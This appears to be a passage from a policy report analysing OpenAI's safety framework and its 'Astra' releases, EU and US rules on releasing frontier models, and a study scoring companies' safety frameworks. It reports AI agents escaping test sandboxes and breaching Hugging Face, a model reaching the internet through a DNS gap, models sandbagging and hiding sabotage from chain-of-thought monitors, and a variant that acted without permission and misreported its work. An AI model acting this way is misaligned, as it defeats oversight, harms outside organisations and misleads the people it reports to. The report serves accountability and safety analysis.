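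One clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other company. The last condition is weak, because if the other company has no safeguards, OpenAI can meet it with very few. The condition on overall risk matters more, but OpenAI could still make the marginal-risk argument that weakening its safeguards adds little to the risk the other model already creates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's main public defence of the Astra release, doesn't mention this clause.

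### A revision that hasn't appeared

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it promised to "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical under the old version.

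OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework by early December. It updated its Model Spec on 29 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, but that document doesn't set conditions for release. OpenAI had said only that it expected to update the framework first, so it hasn't clearly broken a promise. The framework has a long appendix on what might satisfy the High standard but nothing equivalent for Critical, so outsiders can't check whether Astra's safeguards met the standard that was supposed to end the halt.

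### Harm before any release

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped the test environment. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* recounts that they compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that Astra wasn't involved and that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the breach. If that is right, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but wasn't using them in the test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and hadn't covered every training run and test in which a model used tools.

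*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model also accessed an Australian health system database. Incidents like these happen before a release decision is made, so the decision can't prevent them.

Wren's release file has the same gap. Its threat model starts with a criminal who opens an account, and its do-not-cross test uses a sealed copy of a company network, but the file has no entry for the seal failing. The missing entry might look like this.

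| Field | Wren's entry for testing |
|---|---|
| Actor | Wren itself, with no malicious user |
| Aim | To get a good score on a test |
| Steps | 1. Wren looks for a shortcut outside the task. 2. It finds a way out of the test environment. 3. It uses someone else's systems to get the answer. |
| Safeguard at each step | 1. Training against cheating. 2. Isolation from the internet. 3. Monitoring that can stop the test, and the other organisation's defences. |
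| Assumption | The isolation has no gap that a model this capable could find |
| Deadline | Before the first training run or test in which Wren uses tools |

The deadline for the threat model matters most, because a developer that finishes one shortly before launch has already run the tests that the threat model should have covered.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. As with Opus 4, the doubt had consequences, because the framework requires extra safeguards during development even if OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach Critical. OpenAI began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to work on the model. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing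 power as the work being monitored.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It delayed a larger run for future versions of Astra until 28 August but continued smaller runs. On 1 September it declared Astra Critical.

OpenAI slowed development but didn't fully halt it. It can argue that the duty to halt began only when it concluded that Astra was Critical, and that by then it had set and met new security requirements. That reading of the framework is plausible, but it means that OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that it had met it and restarted its largest run, all before announcing that the model was Critical.

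The evidence that Astra was dangerous looks solid. According to OpenAI, the model got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Human experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity only in February.

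The rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were due to get access "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that everyone else could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for weaknesses, but not to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw).

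The highest danger level in OpenAI's framework therefore led to a delay, stronger safeguards and a restricted release, but it did not stop the release. Restricting one function can be a good compromise, because defenders need help finding flaws before criminals do. It works only if the restriction holds, since the ordinary version has the same underlying abilities.

### Whether the safeguards were enough

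OpenAI argued that its safeguards had to cover two dangers: a malicious user, and the model taking harmful actions without permission.

*Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate as its main figure for malicious users. In tests that used jailbreaks to request forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of requests. If each try were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This makes OpenAI's other safeguards important, including classifiers, account monitoring and making the model more cautious with users it considers high-risk. But *Path to Astra* doesn't report how often attacks get past all the safeguards together, which is the figure a risk register needs.

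To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI simulated the conditions of the July breach. It gave each model the hardest hacking tasks and planted targets that the model could attack instead of doing its work. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on Astra's true rate. OpenAI had also already drawn on the July breach in its safety work, so the test provides little evidence about new ways of misbehaving.

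OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, contains the most serious evidence against its own argument. Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out while working, and Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage.

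OpenAI replies that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning, so the model may be able to evade monitoring only on tasks that need little reasoning. This reply reasonably addresses the worry that Astra will misbehave by itself, but it does little to address the risk from malicious users, because someone who gets past the model's refusals can also tell it to hide what it is doing.

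The drop in monitorability also weakens some of the favourable evidence. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, or the monitors may have missed more. OpenAI's own framework anticipated this problem by requiring that the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards hold up even if the model can undermine them. The *Safety overview* acknowledges the need for other ways to check a model's behaviour, but OpenAI released Astra before fully developing them.

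Most of these results show that Astra is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol by some measure, but Astra can also do more damage, so they don't show that it is safe enough. If a new model's safeguards let through half as many attacks but each successful attack does three times as much harm, the total harm is 50% higher. OpenAI may have had a convincing estimate of residual risk in its Safeguards Report, but its public argument relies on comparisons with a less capable model.

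### Results that came after the release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results on 28 September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers the target relies on. All the attacks took place in simulations. According to The Next Web, AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, and nobody had asked the model to attack the targets.

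AISI's result and OpenAI's claim that Astra was more likely to stay within its authorised scope can both be true, because the two organisations tested different situations. AISI's tests ran with the classifiers switched off, so they don't show how often the released product would do this. But they do suggest that Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's tests doesn't carry over to every setting, and that OpenAI depends more on its outer layers of protection than its own tests implied.

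OpenAI (2026) also revised the evidence in its system card on 22 September. According to the change log, it corrected some health results after staff found that they had misconfigured the test, and added Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. Correcting results openly is good practice, but alignment was a large part of the argument for releasing Astra, and customers had been using it for weeks when OpenAI added the new results.

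Evidence that arrives after a release can't justify the decision to release, but it can still change what the company does next. OpenAI hosts Astra, so it can add restrictions or withdraw the model. The framework commits OpenAI to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but doesn't specify what would follow. OpenAI could have settled that before the launch in an uncertainty register. For example, an entry could have said that if outside testers found that Astra exceeded its permissions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra would lose access to certain tools until OpenAI had explained the difference. Better still, OpenAI could have limited Astra to its first group of organisations until AISI had reported, just as Wren's developer stops at 500 customers until outside teams have finished their work.

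### The version that stayed inside

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. According to Mint, the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave false accounts of its actions.

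Part of the cause may be a trade-off. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "laziness", or giving up before a task is finished. A model that pushes through obstacles is more useful, but it may also push through those put there on purpose. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI would investigate the decline and keep refining the model, possibly for later versions.

The decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o withdrawal to treat deception as grounds to block a launch. It is also much closer to a do-not-cross decision than anything that happened to the first Astra. OpenAI hasn't published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, so nobody outside the company can tell how far it fell short or whether earlier models would have passed.

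If the bar was simply that a new model mustn't be worse than the old one, it was easy to apply, because testers could run both models on the same tasks. But such a bar is adequate only if the old model was acceptable. It can also get lower over time if a company tolerates a slight decline with each version, much as NASA came to accept more and more O-ring damage.

OpenAI also gave up less by shelving this version than it would have by shelving the first Astra, because it already had Astra on sale. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back an improved product over safety concerns, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would hold back its only competitive product.

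### Safety cases for training

On 29 September OpenAI published its proposal, "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to *develop*, and the July breach made the reason clear.

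According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the three-part proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

| Part | What it has to show | Examples of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The model is unlikely to try something harmful | Avoid rewarding cheating. Check training data by hand and with AI agents. Track whether the model recognises tests, and set levels at which the run can't continue. |
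| Containment | If it tries, it can't get out | Strengthen the sandboxes (closed environments in which models run), and use unfinished versions of the model to look for gaps |
| Monitoring | If it gets out, someone notices and stops it | Alert a person on call and pause the run automatically. Store records where nobody can alter them. |

OpenAI recommends hiding a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score the model. If graders penalised bad intentions in the written reasoning, the model could learn to leave those intentions out while still acting on them, making them harder for monitors to detect.

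The three parts can support a strong argument if they fail independently. Suppose that a model tries to break out in one run in 100, that containment fails against one attempt in 100, and that monitoring misses one escape in ten. The chance of an unnoticed escape is then

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000 runs.

But a model clever enough to defeat containment may also be clever enough to hide from the monitors. If every model that escapes also evades detection, the chance of an undetected escape is one in 10,000, ten times higher than if the two failures were independent. A safety case has to justify any assumption of independence, and the results on Astra's monitorability are a reason to doubt that assumption.

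OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Its published material is mostly a list of good practices. To turn the list into a safety case, OpenAI would have to state how safe a training run needs to be and show that the practices achieve it. Someone would also need the power to reject the safety case. The Environment Agency can ask the operator of the Cumbrian waste site for more evidence, but OpenAI's proposal has no equivalent reviewer.

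An incident on 20 September shows why the parts need testing together. A research model in training was supposed to have no internet access, but it got past the restrictions through a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted staff after 15 minutes, but Mint reports that they didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later.

In August OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. Either this alert didn't get the highest priority or staff missed the deadline. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though people still need time to decide whether to give one.

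### What has happened since October

*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes new OpenAI rules that correct several weaknesses exposed over the summer. Frontier models now train without live internet access. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also said GPT-6.1 Astra was one of the models it was holding back to allow more time to meet its standards. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement still seems optional.

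Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to resources such as source code, training data and unfinished models, depending on what each assessment needs. The article also reports that California is suing OpenAI and alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a figure not yet tested in court.

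Apollo's work resembles a review of a safety case. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's results on Astra already cast doubt on the claim about monitors.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

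On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader proposal from Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and each company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before a model crossed a limit. The proof for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which became harder with Astra.

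This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as OpenAI's own halt rule was supposed to do. The proposal would use several tests, including *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

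## What European and American law requires before release

The European Union's AI Act and the state laws of California, New York and Illinois require a company to have certain documents ready before it releases a general-purpose AI model, but they don't make it wait for a regulator's approval. The EU's list comes closest to making the four documents compulsory, although its most detailed part is in a voluntary code.

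### A voluntary code for a binding law

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced models because of *systemic risk*, which is risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

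A company can refuse to sign the code, but it then has to show in some other way that it obeys the act. The Commission has confirmed that following the code is an adequate way to show compliance, although it isn't conclusive proof. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

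### The Model Report, item by item

A signatory has to write a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The table matches the report's main items to the four documents.

| Item | What the company provides | Closest document |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | How it built the model, what the model can do, how people are likely to use it, and the principles and system prompt it should follow | None |
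| Reasons for proceeding | A detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and an account of how the company decided | Risk register |
| Safety margins | How much room the company left for error | Uncertainty register |
| Conditions that would undo the argument | Foreseeable changes after which the argument would no longer hold | Uncertainty register |
| Risk identification and modelling | The dangers the company considered and how each could lead to harm | Threat model |
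| Risk analysis | Estimates of probability and severity, all relevant test results, and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Risk register |
| Safeguards | Each measure, how it withstands attack, and its limitations | Risk register |
| External reports | Available reports from outside testers and security reviewers, or the reason no outsider tested the model | None |
| Updates | New results, with a log of what changed and why | Risk register |

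The model description resembles the opening of a system card. The external reports are evidence for the other items. The Model Report has no item devoted to the do-not-cross policy, because the code puts the rules for stopping in a separate document, the company's safety framework.

The most useful item is the list of conditions that would invalidate the argument. After its clean test, Wren stays within its tolerance only if criminals make at most 500 attempts a year, so its developer would list "more than 500 attempts" as a condition. If monitoring later suggested 600, the upper result would be 600 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.6 severe incidents a year, above the limit of 0.5. The developer would then have to reassess the risk and update the report. If the risk was no longer acceptable, the developer would have to reduce it, for example by restricting or withdrawing Wren. Anthropic attached no such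 consequence to most of the doubts it published.

The code is also weaker than a proper uncertainty register. A company has to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model, but it doesn't have to give each one an owner, a plan and a deadline. The UK's nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect a strategy for every significant uncertainty.

The safety margin has to allow for improvements to the model after testing, for testers failing to draw out its full ability, and for people getting round the safeguards. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin and doesn't specify its size. It also allows companies to estimate risk in words, such as "moderate", so it is hard to check how much room a company has left between "moderate" and "high".

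Another item covers changes that affect how the AI Office should think about risk in general. One of the code's examples is a model whose chain of thought has become harder for people to read. This is close to OpenAI's finding that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor.

The AI Office should receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, unredacted except where national security law requires otherwise. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late. The company must still send an interim version without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape. The AI Office could therefore not see the full test results until three weeks after customers start using the model.

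The public may see much less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken their safeguards.

### Four named risks and a rule on not proceeding

Every signatory has to assess four risks.

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:* the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or worse.
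- *Loss of control:* people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence:* the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- *Harmful manipulation:* someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Companies also have to look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include risks to public mental health, so before releasing an update like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, a company following the code would at least have had to consider harms that don't involve an attacker.

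For each of the four risks, a company defines *systemic risk tiers*, another name for capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards each tier requires and estimates when the model will reach the next tier.

OpenAI's published framework has only two cybersecurity thresholds, and Astra has reached the upper one. If OpenAI relies on the code for Astra, it appears to need a third, because the code requires a tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI may have defined one in a version that it gave the AI Office, which is entitled to see the full framework.

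Under the rule on not proceeding, a company may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or soon won't be, the company has to add safeguards and assess the risks again. It also has to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". The rule has no exception for a model with large benefits, so it reads like a do-not-cross policy.

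However, the company writes the criteria for "acceptable" and decides whether the model meets them. The code requires the company to have criteria and justify them, but doesn't specify what they should be. By contrast, an American reactor's safety limits are part of its licence, so the operating company can't change them alone.

Outside testers provide a partial check. An appendix in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the code, requires qualified evaluators with no financial dependence on the company to test the model for each systemic risk. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests.

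A company can skip outside testing if its model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or as one released before the code came out. It can also skip it if it searches early and finds no qualified testers, but then it has to treat the missing evidence as additional uncertainty. This is sensible because the lack of an outside test then counts slightly against release.

### How the Commission has used its powers

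The act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

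The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the AI Office asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. A company risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient.

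On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

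The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they learn that their model was involved, so the deadline doesn't cover breaches they haven't noticed.

Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* reports that the Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, citing a Bloomberg story based on unnamed sources. The act has exemptions for research, but the sources said the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of annual sales. A Commission spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was assessing the answers.

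### Three American states

The three state laws follow a common template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. A large developer has to publish a safety framework and then, for each new model, a transparency report similar to a system card.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
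| Before release | A framework and a transparency report | Much the same as California | A framework and a transparency report, with a summary of the assessment of catastrophic risk |
| Public | Both documents, with some deletions | Much the same as California | Both documents, and an edited audit report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

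In California, smaller developers of frontier models also have to publish the transparency report, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Companies can remove material from the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

SB 53 deals only with catastrophes. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage (Goodwin, 2025). The definition excludes harm from publicly accessible information and harm to which the model didn't materially contribute. Wren's main risk, an attack that stops one mid-sized firm from operating for a week, would normally fall far below the threshold, so the developer could comply with SB 53 without mentioning that risk.

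California's law better addresses what happens before release. It requires the framework to cover catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models. Large developers must also send the state's emergency agency a summary of any assessment of that risk, normally every three months (Morrison Foerster (2025)). A law limited to product launches would not have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which happened during internal testing.

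The state penalties are much smaller than the EU's. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum EU fine of 3% of sales would be $600 million, 200 times the $3 million that Illinois can impose for a repeated violation. Companies probably comply with the state laws more to avoid bad publicity and lawsuits than to avoid the fines.

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Before the governor signed the bill, Hoodline (2026) reported that companies would have to keep the full audit report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, and send copies to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency.

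Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to independent verification. But the auditors check only whether the company complied, so a developer with a weak framework could pass by following it. EU evaluators test the model itself, much as a bank's validators test the bank's models.

The audits are also annual, while the transparency report is due at each launch. A company could release a model in February and replace it in September before an auditor reviewed either decision. The audits are therefore better at finding a pattern of broken promises than at stopping a particular release.

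### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026, it treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It chose this stricter category even though, according to its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, soon claimed that the release broke California law (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for a model with High cyber capabilities, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI didn't appear to have those safeguards before the release. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" its framework, in the words of an analysis for the California Legislature, so breaking the framework would also break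 the law.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capabilities came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had tried to clarify this in the safety report it published with the model.

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cyber capabilities, while OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if the model is also capable of long-range autonomy. OpenAI's reading may be what its staff originally meant, but nobody can tell when the autonomy condition applies unless OpenAI has defined how much autonomy counts and how to measure it.

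The complaint remains an allegation unless California's attorney general acts on it. The state's later lawsuit against OpenAI makes a different allegation, about loss of control.

Even without a ruling, the case shows how a voluntary document becomes binding. SB 53 doesn't define High cyber capabilities or specify what safeguards they require. OpenAI's own framework does both, and the law requires OpenAI to follow it. Whether OpenAI pays a penalty could therefore depend on an unclear sentence in the framework, which before SB 53 might have caused the company only some embarrassment.

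A company should therefore settle what its rules mean well before a launch. OpenAI published its clarification alongside the model, when it had the most reason to prefer the narrower reading. A few worked examples in the framework would help, such as one listing the safeguards needed for a model with High cyber capabilities and little autonomy.

This kind of law also gives companies a reason to promise less, or to write rules vague enough to fit whatever they do later. If one company releases a model without a safeguard it promised, and another releases an equally dangerous model but never promised the safeguard, only the first has broken its framework.

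OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by being cautious and treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof. Another company might conclude that it is safer to wait for proof before applying its stricter category. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 left less reason to wait, because doubt alone was enough to require stronger safeguards.

### Paperwork, or a record that others can check

One objection to all these laws is that the required documents become a formality. On this view, lawyers write them to be hard to fault, staff complete them after the executives have decided, and the company releases the same model it would have released without them.

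The earlier cases partly support this objection. NASA documented its waiver for the booster joint and JPMorgan documented its limit breaches, but neither record led anyone to stop. A company can also comply with the EU's code on paper only, because it can choose its own criteria, describe the risk as "moderate" and send the full report after the launch.

A document creates a record that other people can check. Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary promises into public accountability that people can check and enforce. The Midas Project relied on such records in its GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. It had no access to the model or to OpenAI's internal discussions, but it compared OpenAI's published rule with the company's published account of the release, and OpenAI had to explain the difference.

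In July, the founder of the Midas Project and the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that a model OpenAI was using internally seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical (Fortune, 2026). Their reading may have been wrong, but they could ask OpenAI a precise question because the company had published the definition.

The record is most useful to outside reviewers when it contains raw evidence, since they can do little with an assurance that testing was thorough. The random samples in an EU Model Report let a reviewer see what the model was asked, how it answered and whether the company scored the answer fairly. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and a company must keep its descriptions of the tests and safeguards for at least ten years after release.

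Checking compliance takes staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that the Commission would have to change its hiring rules to attract the best specialists. The Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, etailment reports. The AI Office could use them to rerun a company's tests and compare the results with the Model Report.

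## How AI companies' frameworks compare with engineering and finance

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, and companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give regulators a framework. In both places, the company writes most of the content. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in twelve companies' frameworks against criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%.

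### How the study scored the frameworks

The researchers did this work at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk. They took a model framework that several of them had helped write earlier in 2025 and broke it down into 65 criteria in four groups.

| Group | What the criteria cover | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known dangers, unknown dangers, and how each could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
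| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and measurable limits based on that | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges the decision and who audits it | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

For each criterion, a framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial treatment with few details 25%, and a decent one with important gaps 50%. Wording such as "we may" earned less than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, two others reviewed it, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

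The researchers weighted the criteria within each group by perceived importance, but the four groups count equally. Anthropic's total is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4, or about 34%. OpenAI came second with 33%, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. Ten of the twelve frameworks scored below 25%, which is what a framework would score if it partially addressed every criterion with few details.

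Stelling and colleagues calculated the last column of the table by combining the highest score any company achieved on each criterion. The result, 54%, is three times the median, and a company could reach it by copying promises its competitors have already published. The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because other industries have long had auditors and risk committees that AI companies could simply adopt, whereas good methods for measuring AI risk may not exist yet.

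### What the frameworks leave out

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions, but the companies are much vaguer about how much risk they would accept. The highest score for setting a risk tolerance was Meta's 22%, and no company stated its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm by the number of deaths and dollars of damage, but doesn't state what chance of that harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a complete tolerance: less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

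Ziosi and colleagues follow the standard sequence, in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, then analyses the risk and compares the result with those criteria. A company that hasn't set criteria has to justify the release some other way, as OpenAI did when it compared Astra with a less capable model. Ziosi and colleagues also don't count accepting a risk as mitigating it, because acceptance doesn't reduce any harm. By that definition, OpenAI's chief executive doesn't mitigate a residual risk by accepting it, though the record shows who took responsibility.

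Ziosi and colleagues sort the open problems in this field into three kinds: scientists don't agree on the answer, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people agree on what to do but haven't done it. Setting the missing tolerances is a decision about values, so a company can do it even though nobody can yet reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. It would still face the scientific problem of finding out whether a model meets the tolerance. The UK's nuclear waste regulators set a tolerance of one in a million a year for periods that nobody will live to observe.

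The frameworks are also weak on unknown dangers. Nine companies scored zero for promising to look for kinds of risk not already on their lists, and the other three scored at most 10%. OpenAI's first framework included a team to find new categories of risk, but its current one doesn't. The GPT-4o update shows why such a search matters, because none of OpenAI's release tests tracked sycophancy.

The median score for safeguards against loss of control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be reasonable, since nobody has solved the problem, but it leaves outsiders unable to judge how prepared a company is.

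Independent checks were scarce too. Of the twelve companies, eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, seven on internal audit, and all twelve on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

### How much the scores prove

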